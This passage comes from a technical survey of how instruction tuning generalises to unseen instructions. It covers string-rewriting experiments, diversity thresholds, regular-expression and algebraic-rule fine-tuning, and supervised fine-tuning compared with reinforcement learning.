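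Wurgaft and colleagues differ from Raventós and colleagues on what happens above the threshold. They found that even with many tasks, further training slowly moved their transformers back towards memorising. In their view, the threshold reflects how long a network has trained as well as how many tasks it has seen. They also found that wider networks memorise more, which they attribute to a smaller penalty on complexity. This is hard to reconcile with the FLAN researchers' suggestion that small models fail on unseen tasks because learning the training tasks uses up the models' capacity.

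The equation suggests that exact rules and ordinary requests differ, although Wurgaft and colleagues tested neither. In regression, memorising has a lower loss because a few noisy examples leave the task uncertain. An exact rule leaves no uncertainty, so a model that reads and applies it correctly has no loss. *L*<sub>G</sub> − *L*<sub>M</sub> is then zero, and only complexity matters, however long training lasts. A request for a tiramisu recipe leaves most of the wording open, so a model that has stored the reference recipe will predict it better than one that can only write a good recipe. Repeated training on the same open-ended pairs should therefore favour memorising, whereas training on exact rules should not.

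### Theorems about new tasks

The formal results that apply directly to instruction tuning rest on restrictive assumptions. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) argues that performance depends on the range of the instructions and how informative they are. In its account, the most informative of several instructions with similar meanings supplies most of the benefit. But the argument assumes that different instructions contribute independently. This rules out the effect in the storage calculation, where many rules together make the general procedure worthwhile even though no single rule does.

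Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, prove a result about transfer to new tasks. They consider tasks with *T* steps and *D* possible operations at each step, which gives *D*<sup>T</sup> tasks in all. According to their theorem, a suitable learner can identify a new task with at most a 2% chance of error after training on

$$n \geq D \ln(100\,DT)$$

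randomly chosen tasks. A counting argument shows where such a number comes from. The chance that a particular operation never occurs at a particular step in *n* tasks is at most *e*<sup>−n/D</sup>. There are *DT* combinations of operation and step, so the chance of missing any of them is at most *DT* · *e*<sup>−n/D</sup>, which is 1% when *n* equals the bound. Once the learner has seen every part, it can recognise new combinations.

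The main test was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s at certain secret positions. The transformer had to infer the positions from examples in the prompt. When it wrote out a running result after each position, training on 122 tasks was enough for more than 95% accuracy on about 6,400 unseen tasks with seven secret positions among 15. In a simpler version without the intermediate results, transformers did only slightly better than chance, no matter how many tasks they trained on.

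The theorem assumes that training supplies unlimited examples of each task, that the examples can distinguish the operations, and that the training tasks are a uniform random sample. Under these assumptions some learner succeeds, but it need not be a transformer trained in the usual way. The sampling assumption matters in practice. When the researchers excluded every task with position 5 as the second secret position, accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing. When they excluded every task that combined positions 4 and 6, accuracy on those was 96.2%. A large training set can therefore be inadequate if it never includes one part of a task in one of its roles.

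### From examples to descriptions

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) point out in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* that most of this theory concerns learning from examples in the prompt. Learning from a description is a different problem, which *Learning from Task Descriptions* (2020) characterises as translating language into a function that can then run on any input. Examples provide evidence about a task, and more of them can correct a wrong first guess, but a model that misreads a description such as "List everyone the article quotes" gets no such correction.

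Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, include both instructions and examples in one formal model. They assume that each prompt comes from one of a finite set of tasks *t*, and that each task has its own probability *p*(*i* | *t*) of appearing with instruction *i*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a task given only the instruction is

$$p(t \mid i) = \frac{p(i \mid t)\,p(t)}{\sum_{t'} p(i \mid t')\,p(t')}$$

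If the training data paired an instruction only with tasks other than the intended one, the intended task gets a probability of zero. Tong and colleagues give the example of "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but usually "undo" in text about code. If the instruction never occurred in training, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the training distribution does not determine what the model should do.

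To obtain a result for such instructions, Tong and colleagues assume that a model's scores extend smoothly from a familiar instruction to the new one. The training data do not determine how the scores extend. Under this assumption, they show that an idealised predictor's error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, as long as pre-training included the task. The guarantee holds only when the prompt contains enough examples, and a model following an unseen instruction usually has none.

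Nguyen and colleagues instead treat a description as advance information about a task and measure how many examples it can replace. In linear regression with five dimensions, a very precise description that is always relevant replaces about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that it concerns the wrong task, it replaces only about 4.7 when the prompt contains no examples, and making it more precise hardly helps. Transformers trained on such data learned how much to rely on descriptions. When 90% of the descriptions in training were relevant, the transformers gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even in tests where every description was relevant. By analogy, instruction pairs whose responses often disregard the instruction might teach a model to give instructions less weight. The analogy is limited because these transformers received each description as a vector in the same coordinates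 as the task, so they did not have to learn how to interpret it.

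## String rewriting as a minimal model of instruction following

In most of the theory so far, a model infers its task from examples or receives it as a vector. In string rewriting, the model receives an explicit instruction. This is one of the few settings in which researchers have measured how many different instructions a network must train on before it can follow new ones. Zhang and two colleagues published their experiments in February 2024, then revised and extended them in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), *Only-IF* (2024) and *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics* (2025). For the experiments in this section, they trained small networks from scratch, so none of the answers could have come from pre-training.

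### The task

The instruction is a rule *x* → *y*, where *x* and *y* are strings of letters. The model also receives an input string. It has to replace the leftmost occurrence of *x* in the input with *y* and leave everything else unchanged.

The rule `aa → bac` turns the input `caaba` into `cbacba`, replacing `aa` with `bac` and keeping the other letters. If the string to be replaced occurs more than once, only the leftmost copy changes, so `iss → art` turns `mississippi` into `martissippi`. When the input is `canada`, which does not contain `iss`, the correct output is also `canada`. Zhang and colleagues call such a case a no-op.

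The vocabulary has 29 tokens: the 26 lowercase letters, a separator, and markers for the beginning and end. The model receives *x*, *y* and the input with separators between them. Nothing explains this format, so the model has to learn from the training pairs that the first string is the one to search for and the second is its replacement.

### Markov algorithms

A rewrite of this kind is the basic step of a Markov algorithm, a model of computation named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Markov Jr. A Markov algorithm is an ordered list of rules. Each step applies the first rule in the list that has a match, replaces the leftmost match, and returns to the top of the list. The process ends when no rule applies or after a rule marked as final is applied.

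Three rules are enough to convert a binary number into a row of tally marks, written here as the letter `t`:

1. `t0 → 0tt`
2. `1 → 0t`
3. `0 →` (nothing)

The binary number 101 is five, so the result should be five tallies.

| Current string | Rules tried | Next string |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 fails, 2 applies | 0t01 |
| 0t01 | 1 applies | 00tt1 |
| 00tt1 | 1 fails, 2 applies | 00tt0t |
| 00tt0t | 1 applies | 00t0ttt |
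| 00t0ttt | 1 applies | 000ttttt |
| 000ttttt | 1 and 2 fail, 3 applies | 00ttttt |
| 00ttttt | 1 and 2 fail, 3 applies | 0ttttt |
| 0ttttt | 1 and 2 fail, 3 applies | ttttt |
| ttttt | all three fail | (end) |

The run contains 8 rewrites and 11 failed attempts. If a language model did this work one rule at a time, each failed attempt would be a no-op, so recognising that a rule does not apply matters as much as applying it. Zhang and colleagues give a more elaborate example that uses Greek letters as temporary markers to append the reverse of a string to the original. It turns `abb` into `abbbba` in 11 rewrites.

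Markov algorithms are Turing-complete, which means they can carry out any computation that a computer program can, given enough time and space.

### The case for rules as a stand-in for instructions

Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that the task "subsumes the essence of instruction-following" and call it a powerful proxy for instruction tuning. The model receives an instruction and an input, and must work out whether the instruction applies and what it requires.

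String-rewriting tasks are useful in large part because researchers can vary the number of rules and the number of inputs per rule independently.

In *Only-IF*, Zhang and colleagues add that the task separates instruction following from recalling knowledge and reasoning in several steps, which usually accompany it. They think a model can learn the core of instruction following from rewrites "without the overhead of more complex operations". In the paper's first version, they also argue from Turing completeness that the task is quite general, since a model able to rewrite strings by any rule could serve as a general model of computation.

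The argument from control is convincing, since no collection of real instructions allows such clean comparisons. But separating instruction following from knowledge limits which requests string rewriting can represent. A rewriting rule contains everything the model needs to produce the output, as does a request like "Change Tuesday to Wednesday in this email". "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" requires the model to supply the recipe itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the first version that their abstraction may leave out factors such as language and knowledge from pre-training, but say these are not their main concern.

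String rewriting is also unusual in having exact answers. If Wurgaft and colleagues' account extends to instructions, networks may generalise more easily from exact rules than from the same number of open-ended requests.

### The networks and the data

Zhang and colleagues used the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Their networks had 6 layers, 4 attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers, which would give about 5 million parameters with GPT-2's standard proportions. They trained each network for 50 passes over its data, with the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning. Each test set had 100,000 examples, all with rules absent from training.

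The rules were much longer than `aa → bac`. In most runs, the patterns had 20 letters and the inputs had 50. There are about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> strings of 20 letters, so a random test pattern will practically never resemble a training pattern. A network that only recognises rules similar to those it has stored should therefore almost always fail. To check that the results did not depend on these lengths, the researchers also tried inputs of 100 and 200 letters with patterns of 40 and 50.

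### The diversity threshold

In the main experiment, every network trained on one million examples in which the rule always applied, and only the number of different rules varied. Networks trained on fewer than about 300 rules never handled unseen ones, even though a network trained on 10 rules saw 100,000 examples of each. Networks trained on 1,000 or more rules always did, including those trained on a million rules, which saw each rule only once. Accuracy rose abruptly at around 400 rules.

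The total number of examples stayed the same, so more data cannot explain the improvement. The networks with more rules were even trained on fewer examples of each. This is much clearer evidence for the value of instruction diversity than the experiments on ordinary tasks could provide.

The exact threshold is less certain. Zhang and colleagues describe a sharp transition at around 400 rules, but give the threshold as 500 when they compare this experiment with the no-op runs. In the 2025 version, they define the minimum number of rules as 300 in one paragraph and use 500 in another. Part of the confusion may come from treating the last failure, the middle of the rise and the first good result as the same point. The experiment also cannot locate the threshold precisely, because it tested rule counts in steps of 100 from 100 to 600 and then jumped to 1,000. The data support only a rough estimate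 of a few hundred rules.

Even that figure applies to only one network size and one amount of training. Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold changed with network size in linear regression, but Zhang and colleagues report no string-rewriting runs with other sizes. In the 2025 version, they leave checking their findings on other architectures to future work.

They also state in the first version that they have no theory to explain their results. A lack of room to memorise the rules is unlikely to be the explanation. Storing a rule with 20 letters on each side takes about 188 bits, so 400 rules take about 75,000 bits. At just one bit per parameter, the network could store roughly 25,000 such rules.

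Research on in-context learning suggests another explanation. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a small transformer in which separate parts learn to memorise and to generalise. They found that the parts' relative learning speed, rather than limited capacity, determined which prevailed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports two thresholds. At the first, memorising becomes slower than generalising, because more diverse data take longer to memorise while the general mechanism forms in about the same time. The second probably reflects a limit on how many tasks the network can represent.

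The string-rewriting results would fit a difference in speed between memorising rules and learning a general procedure. A network trained on 100 rules might memorise them quickly, after which its training loss would be close to zero and further training would do little to teach it the general procedure. With 1,000 rules, it might learn the general procedure before it memorised them all. Testing this would require tracking the networks during training, but Zhang and colleagues report only their final accuracy.

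### Rules that do not apply

In a further set of runs, 10% to 50% of the training examples were no-ops, in which the rule did not apply. Accuracy on no-ops was high regardless of the number of rules. Accuracy on replacements was near zero with few rules and rose sharply at around 400, much as before. Networks trained on fewer rules than that had learned to copy every input.

An average over both kinds of example would hide this failure. If half the test examples are no-ops, a network that always copies its input would score 50% without applying any rule.

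Zhang and colleagues attribute the copying to how often no-ops occur. If 10% of 100,000 examples are no-ops and the rest are split evenly among 100 rules, there are 10,000 no-ops but only 900 replacements for each rule, so copying is about eleven times as common as any particular replacement. Copying is also close to the right answer when the rule applies, since most of the output usually consists of letters from the input.

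The share of no-ops made little difference, although according to the first version, networks needed slightly fewer rules when no-ops were rarer. These runs show that a network can learn both to check whether a rule applies and to carry it out. But if the absent patterns were random, the check was easy, because a random pattern rarely matches more than a few letters of the input. Testing on inputs that contain 19 of the pattern's 20 letters in the right order would show whether the network compares the whole pattern.

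### Uneven training sets

Real collections contain many examples of some tasks and very few of others. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues divided the million examples unevenly among 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 rules, using a power law with the density

$$f(x) = \alpha x^{\alpha - 1}$$

where α is the shape parameter. With 10,000 rules or more, the networks generalised well even when the distribution was very uneven. With 1,000 rules, accuracy dropped steeply once it became uneven enough.

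Accuracy falls when α is smaller than 0.2, although Zhang and colleagues mistakenly write in the later versions that it falls when α is larger than 0.2. This follows from the axis of their plot, which runs from a uniform distribution through 2, 1 and 0.5 down to 0.03, with the most uneven distributions at the lowest values. Their explanation in the May 2024 version also concerns values below 0.2.

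Their explanation is that more than half of the 1,000 rules then each make up less than 0.1% of the examples, which leaves fewer than 500 effective rules. This cutoff is too high, because 0.1% is the average share for 1,000 rules and amounts to 1,000 examples, while one example per rule was enough in the main experiment.

A better explanation may be that some rules disappear from the training set altogether. Zhang and colleagues do not spell out how they turned the density into numbers of examples. Suppose they drew a random weight for each rule from the power law, which would fit the order of the values on their axis. With *I* rules and a million examples, the number of rules that can expect at least one example is then about

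$$I\left[1 - \left(\frac{I\,\alpha}{(1+\alpha)\,10^{6}}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

For 1,000 rules, this gives about 820 at α = 0.2, 490 at 0.07 and 270 at 0.03, so the number falls through the threshold range at the same values of α where accuracy collapses. With 10,000 rules, about 2,200 remain even at 0.03. If this reconstruction is right, uneven data hurt mainly by reducing the number of different rules, and a large enough collection can lose most of its rules and still have enough.

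### Inputs with more than one match

The inputs matter as well as the rules. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on inputs that contained the pattern a fixed number of times and tested them on inputs with 1 to 20 occurrences. The table shows the networks' accuracy on unseen rules.

| Occurrences in training inputs | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
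| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The researchers see this as further evidence that instruction diversity matters, and accuracy did rise with the number of rules, but varying the inputs had at least as large an effect. For networks trained on 1,000 rules and inputs with one occurrence, doubling the number of rules raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.71, while mixing the numbers of occurrences raised it to 0.94. With 500 rules, networks failed completely without mixed inputs and reached 0.62 with them. The diversity threshold therefore also depends on how varied the inputs are.

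In the top row of the table, every training input contains the pattern only once, so the pairs do not show whether to replace the leftmost occurrence, the rightmost or all of them. A network that replaced the rightmost or all of them would be correct only on the 5% of test inputs with a single occurrence. The network with 2,000 rules scored 0.71, so it must usually have replaced the leftmost, as the researchers intended. It probably did so because of how it searches the string, and it might not resolve other ambiguities as intended.

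The reported lengths of 20 letters for patterns and 50 for inputs cannot apply to these runs, because twenty separate copies of a 20-letter pattern would take 400 letters.

### Restricted families of rules

So far, diversity has meant the number of different rules. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it matters how much the rules differ. They created three families in which both sides of every rule follow a set structure:

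- **Repeated:** each letter appears *k* times in a row, as in `aaabbbccc` for *k* = 3.
- **Periodic:** a block of letters appears *k* times, as in `abcabc` for *k* = 2.
- **Mirrored:** a block alternates with its reverse until there are *k* blocks, as in `abccbaabc` for *k* = 3.

A larger *k* leaves less variety. In this experiment, the patterns had 60 letters and the inputs had 500. A structured pattern has 60/*k* letters that can vary freely: 20 when *k* is 3, two when *k* is 30, and one when *k* is 60. In the last case, each family contains 26 patterns.

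The researchers trained networks on rules with *k* of at least 3 and tested them on rules with lower values, including unrestricted rules. Networks trained on a single family of rules handled unseen rules with the same *k* but scored zero on rules with lower values and on unrestricted rules. Combining the repeated and periodic families in training did not help.

Networks trained on all three families generalised to lower *k* and to unrestricted rules, even though every rule in their training had a special structure. The number of rules still mattered. Networks trained on 500 or fewer always failed, while those trained on 5,000 reached high accuracy. For a given number of rules, performance was worse when the training set included higher values of *k*. The researchers tried ranges of *k* from 3–4 up to 3–60.

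A network trained on one family can probably rely on a shortcut. For example, if letters always come in blocks of at least three, the network can identify a block without keeping track of every position. The shortcut works for new rules of the same family but fails on ordinary strings. With three families, learning to copy and compare letter by letter may be easier than learning a separate shortcut for each.

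It is unclear why three families worked when two did not. Zhang and colleagues describe only one pair, repeated with periodic, so the improvement may have come from including the mirrored family rather than from the number of families.

### What Turing completeness adds

The appeal to Turing completeness is the weakest part of the case for string rewriting. A Markov algorithm produces the right result only if every step is correct, and even simple algorithms take many steps. Zhang and colleagues measured single steps. In the May 2024 version of their paper, they acknowledge that performing many rewrites reliably and handling a large number of rules would be difficult in practice.

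Suppose a model performs each step correctly with probability *p*, errors are independent, and the model never corrects itself. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*<sup>n</sup>. At 99% accuracy per step, this is about 37% for 100 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task can be for a given chance of success *s*:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

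A network that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy the figure is about 693 steps, and at 94%, the best score in the table of occurrences, it is about 11. Converting 101 into tallies takes 19 attempts, and a network with 94% accuracy would have roughly a 31% chance of getting through them all.

Much larger models also struggle with long chains of rewrites. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) tested whether four commercial models released between June 2025 and April 2026 could simulate 116 random Turing machines one transition at a time. A Turing machine, another model of computation, reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each transition, the language models had to work out a string substitution from the machine's table and apply it to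 a string representing the tape.

Accuracy dropped sharply after 20 transitions. From 60 transitions onward, fewer than a quarter of runs by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were still correct. If errors are independent, a 25% success rate at 60 transitions corresponds to about 97.7% accuracy per transition. A few runs reached the maximum of 128 transitions. All the models did better when shown their earlier steps than when shown only the current string, even though the current string contains everything needed for the next step.

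*Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models in a similar way on tag systems, a Turing-complete relative of string rewriting. Each step of a tag system reads the front of a queue of symbols, removes some symbols from the front and adds others to the end. *LEAD* (2026) finds the same decline in long algorithmic tasks and puzzles, even when each step is simple.

A more basic objection is that Turing completeness has little to do with following new instructions. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, used a rewriting system of 1,857 fixed rules that can simulate any computation. They found a prompt with which Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct applied every rule correctly. They then got the same result from untrained networks with random weights by training a separate encoder and decoder to translate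 the symbols into a suitable form. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not give it the capacity for universal computation.

Their system also shows that a model could be universal without being able to follow any unseen rule. A network that could apply only those 1,857 memorised rules could run any computation, but it would fail all of Zhang and colleagues' tests. A network that handles unseen rules with 99% accuracy is also not a reliable computer. Turing completeness shows that rewrites can be combined into any computation, but it is no evidence that networks learn to follow English instructions the way they learn to follow rewriting rules.

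### One task or many

Zhang and colleagues count every rule as a separate instruction, and success on an unseen rule as generalisation to an unseen task. One could instead define a single task, replacing the leftmost *x* in a string by *y*, with the rule as part of the input. Success on an unseen rule would then be only transfer to new inputs. Finlayson and colleagues raised the same ambiguity about SCAN, where a command can count either as a task or as an input.

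There is a strong case for describing string rewriting as a single task. A programmer would write one function for all the rules and pass *x* and *y* to it as arguments. Few people would consider "replace cat with dog" and "replace cat with cow" different skills. The only operator in a rewriting rule is the arrow, which always means the same thing, whereas the regular expressions that Finlayson and colleagues used contain operators, such as the star in `a*b`, whose meanings a model has to learn and combine in new ways. Zhang and colleagues also treat copying as one task shared by all the rules when they explain the no-op results, and if copying is a single task, replacing seems to be one too.

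On this view, the threshold is the number of different arguments a network must be trained on before it learns one function. That would still be a useful result, but it would not show how a model learns to perform operations it was never trained on.

The restricted families provide the best evidence that replacing a string is not always a single task for a network, even though it is for a programmer. If it were, thousands of repeated-letter rules should have been enough to learn it, but networks trained on those rules scored zero on ordinary strings. They had learned a procedure that worked for one kind of rule. Only training on a mixture of all three families produced a procedure that worked for every kind. Whether a set of instructions forms one task therefore depends partly on what the network has learned, not only on how a person would describe it.

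The mixed networks also succeeded on test rules from a wider distribution than the training rules, which goes beyond ordinary transfer to new inputs. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a similar change in linear regression. As the training functions became more diverse, transformers switched from a solution that worked only for functions like those in training to one that worked for all linear functions.

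The reply answers part of the objection. It shows that learning to use whatever an instruction contains is harder than it looks, and that it requires instructions that differ in kind as well as in number. A model that cannot do this will not follow instructions of any sort. But the operation is the same in all these experiments. Learning to replace strings does not require a network to learn what "delete", "reverse" or "duplicate" would mean, and the rule format cannot express them as general operations. A stricter test would train a network on several operations and then describe a new one in terms of their parts. Zhang and colleagues later moved towards richer instructions with experiments on encrypted rewriting and algebraic rules, using pre-trained models.

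## Rule tasks given to models that are already pre-trained

The string-rewriting networks were trained from scratch, whereas instruction tuning starts from a base model that can already follow some instructions. Zhang and colleagues point out that most pre-trained models replace strings accurately before any fine-tuning, so a high score afterwards would show little about what the fine-tuning taught. A useful experiment needs either a rule the base model cannot yet apply or a familiar task in which the researchers change what the instruction means.

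### Regular expressions as instructions

In 2022, Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned ByT5-Large, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that reads text character by character, to decide whether a string of a's and b's matches a regular expression. Pre-training on ordinary text alone did not seem to teach this skill, since GPT-3 did no better than guessing when they gave it worked examples in the prompt.

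In the expression `(a(a|b))*`, the inner brackets stand for either letter, so the whole expression means an a followed by a or b, repeated any number of times. The string `abaa` fits because it is `ab` followed by `aa`. The string `aba` does not fit because no letter follows its last a, and `baab` does not fit because it starts with b. To judge such strings, a model has to track whether it is at an odd or an even position.

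The training set had 1,000 expressions with 20 strings each, the best ratio the researchers found for 20,000 examples in total. In string rewriting, one example per rule was enough. This may be because a rewritten string shows in detail what the rule did, whereas "True" or "False" gives the model a single bit of information. The test set had 500 new expressions with about 200 strings each, and none of them described the same set of strings as a training expression.

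The model's accuracy averaged 97.1% across test expressions. Finlayson and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, the share of expressions on which the model is right at least 90% of the time, because a model can classify many strings correctly while interpreting the expression incorrectly. The model reached that threshold on 89.6% of the expressions and made no errors on 69.9%.

The model learned 91.9% of the expressions that need no counting in cycles, but only 71.9% of those that do, such as `(aa)*`, which requires an even number of a's. The researchers connect this gap to theoretical work on transformers' difficulty with periodic patterns. Having to answer at once may also have contributed. In Abedsoltan and colleagues' parity experiment, transformers stayed near chance at a similar kind of counting until they could write down intermediate results.

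The number of strings an expression matches made an even larger difference. The model learned 95.1% of the expressions that match at most 64 strings of up to 14 letters, and 57.5% of the others. `(aa)*` matches 8 such strings, and `(a(a|b))*` matches 255. Finlayson and colleagues speculate that imprecise instructions, which leave many ways to comply, are harder in general. The analogy is loose, because a regular expression is never vague about whether a string matches. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that small sets of strings are easier to approximate with trivial patterns. For `ab|b`, a model can reject any string longer than two letters by its length alone.

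Expressions with more operators were also harder. The model learned 80.3% of those with six operators, compared with 92.9% or 95.2% of those with fewer (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy also fell when judging a string required more memory, measured by the number of different states that the smallest possible string-checking machine passes through. For `abaa` in the example, there are two states, "odd number of letters so far" and "even number so far". The researchers suggest that instructions in general are harder to follow when the next step depends on a longer history of steps.

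Finally, they built a harder collection, Hard RegSet. Every expression in it requires counting in cycles and matches more than 64 strings, and every string needs at least five states. The table shows how well the model did when trained and tested on each collection.

| Training expressions | Test expressions | Mean accuracy | Learned to at least 90% | Learned perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 97.1% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
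| Hard | Hard | 88.9% | 65.6% | 15.2% |
| Ordinary | Hard | 77.2% | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Hard | Ordinary | 66.8% | 11.0% | 3.8% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where a model trained on 1,000 hard expressions learned only 11.0% of the ordinary ones, although both collections use the same few operators. It had evidently not learned what the star and the bar mean in general. The networks trained on one restricted family of rewriting rules failed in much the same way, so pre-training did not remove the problem. The scores are out of date, since they come from a 2022 model.

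### Replacement followed by encryption

Zhang and colleagues made string rewriting hard enough for a pre-trained model by adding an encryption step. The instruction gives a word to find, a replacement and a number. Before putting the replacement into the sentence, the model has to encrypt it with a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter that many places along the alphabet. If the instruction is to replace "cat" with "dog" using the number 3, then "The cat slept" becomes "The grj slept". A sentence without "cat" stays the same.

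They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 40,000 sequences and tested it on 5,000. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote sentences around words from two dictionaries with no words in common, one for training and one for testing. In both sets, 40% of the examples were no-ops. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. About 2,000 training steps of 64 sequences each, or roughly three passes over the data, were enough.

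With few different instructions, the model solved only the no-ops. Its accuracy on the other cases improved as the number of instructions grew, much as in the networks trained from scratch. In one comparison with 9,000 instructions, the researchers removed half of the examples. Accuracy held up when they removed examples equally across instructions but fell when they removed more from some instructions than from others. In the later version of their paper, they add that uneven data did less harm as the number of rules increased.

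The experiment confirms that a pre-trained model can also fall back on copying when its training instructions are too few. It is less informative about new tasks, because only the words were new. A Caesar cipher has only 25 keys that change anything, so the model had almost certainly practised every test key, and the operation was always to replace and then encrypt. Zhang and colleagues describe Llama-2 as already able to replace strings and shift letters, and as needing training only to understand the instruction. They do not report how well the untuned model does with worked examples in its prompt, so it is hard to tell how much of the skill it already had. They also plot their accuracies without stating them, and give no threshold to compare with the few hundred rules that networks trained from scratch needed.

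### Algebraic rules

Rewriting rules contain fixed letters. In an algebraic identity, a letter can stand for a whole expression, so a model has to work out what each letter refers to before it can apply the rule. Zhang and colleagues give this example:

- **Rule:** a² − b² = (a + b) × (a − b)
- **Input:** ((2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)²)³ + (log(5t) − cos 4k)
- **Output:** ((2x + 5 + 3y − 6) × (2x + 5 − (3y − 6)))³ + (log(5t) − cos 4k)

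The model must find the difference of two squares inside the larger expression, match a to 2x + 5 and b to 3y − 6, rewrite that part and copy everything else.

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3, a seven-billion-parameter base model, on a total of 50,000 examples divided among 10, 20 or 40 rules, so using more rules meant fewer examples of each. The published version reports the model's accuracy on unseen rules for two levels of nesting in the expressions that replace the letters.

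| Training rules | Nesting depth 3 | Nesting depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

More varied rules helped at both depths, but three points per curve are too few to show a threshold. At depth 3, nearly all the improvement came between 20 and 40 rules, and at depth 4 most of it came between 10 and 20. With ten rules, the pre-trained models already reached accuracies of 0.33 and 0.44, while string-rewriting networks trained from scratch scored zero with 200. Pre-training is a likely reason, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

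Pre-training also makes the result ambiguous, because a model that applies an unseen identity correctly may be following the rule in the prompt or recalling algebra it already knew. Testing the model on false identities would distinguish these explanations. If told that a² − b² = a + 2b, the model should write a + 2b if it is following the instruction and (a + b) × (a − b) if it is relying on memory.

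In a second experiment, the researchers wanted the model to specialise in one set of rules and apply them to more deeply nested expressions than it had trained on. They replaced some of the specialised examples with examples of other rules, keeping the total fixed. According to the caption of their graph, they tried ratios of other to specialised examples of 1:49, 5:45 and 10:40. With 40 other rules, accuracy was 0.19, 0.40 and 0.26. With 20, it was 0.16, 0.27 and 0.22. In both cases, accuracy was highest when other rules made up a tenth of the data and fell when they made up a fifth.

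With the mixture held constant, increasing the number of other rules from 5 to 40 also raised accuracy from about 0.07 to about 0.35. Using 40 rules instead of 20 in the specialised set made almost no difference. Even the best specialist got only 40% of the deeper expressions right.

### The claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises

A more pessimistic view of training on pairs became popular in 2025. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks where they could change a rule after training. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images.

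In the first task, a card game called GeneralPoints, the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each exactly once. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, so a king, 6, 4 and 2 could give 10 + 6 + 4 × 2. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, which made that answer wrong and 13 × 2 − 6 + 4 right. Every prompt included the current rule. The second task was to find a route through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left".

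Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already received some supervised fine-tuning, and used the same amount of computing. In the text versions of the tasks, reinforcement learning raised success with the new card values from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In navigation, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. The image versions showed the same pattern.

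In the navigation task, the starting checkpoint could already use the new directions 80.8% of the time, so most of the gap between the two methods comes from an ability that supervised fine-tuning destroyed. The title instead suggests that reinforcement learning builds a general skill and supervised fine-tuning does not. In the card game, reinforcement learning gained only 3.5 points, and the gain depended on a set-up that let the model revise its answer during training after feedback from a checking program. In a separate comparison with equal computing, performance on the new rule improved by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.48 when it had one.

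Chu and colleagues do not recommend dropping supervised fine-tuning. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the untuned Llama model, every run failed because the model's answers were too long and unstructured for the program to score. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore performance on new rules when it started from a checkpoint with too much supervised fine-tuning. The idea of a gap between the two methods remains influential. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, starts from this gap and tries to close it by filtering the fine-tuning data.

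### Frozen prompts

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked for the cause of the failure. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, and a version of the same card game. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 Sokoban positions, each with the right next move, and on 10,000 card problems with solutions.

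In every Sokoban training example, the moves were called "up", "down", "left" and "right". The tests renamed them. In one version, the prompt defined 1 as up, 2 as down, 3 as left and 4 as right, and the correct answers used those numbers. The puzzles were no harder. Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the original names and Llama solved 92%, but neither solved any when the names were numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols.

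Early in training, most of the models' answers used the names that the prompt prescribed, but this share dropped quickly. Lin and colleagues propose that a fixed prompt teaches a model to disregard the parts that never change. In their account, the model learns to connect board positions with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", and treats the list of permitted moves as irrelevant. The training data has the same gap as a set of pairs that all say "Translate into French".

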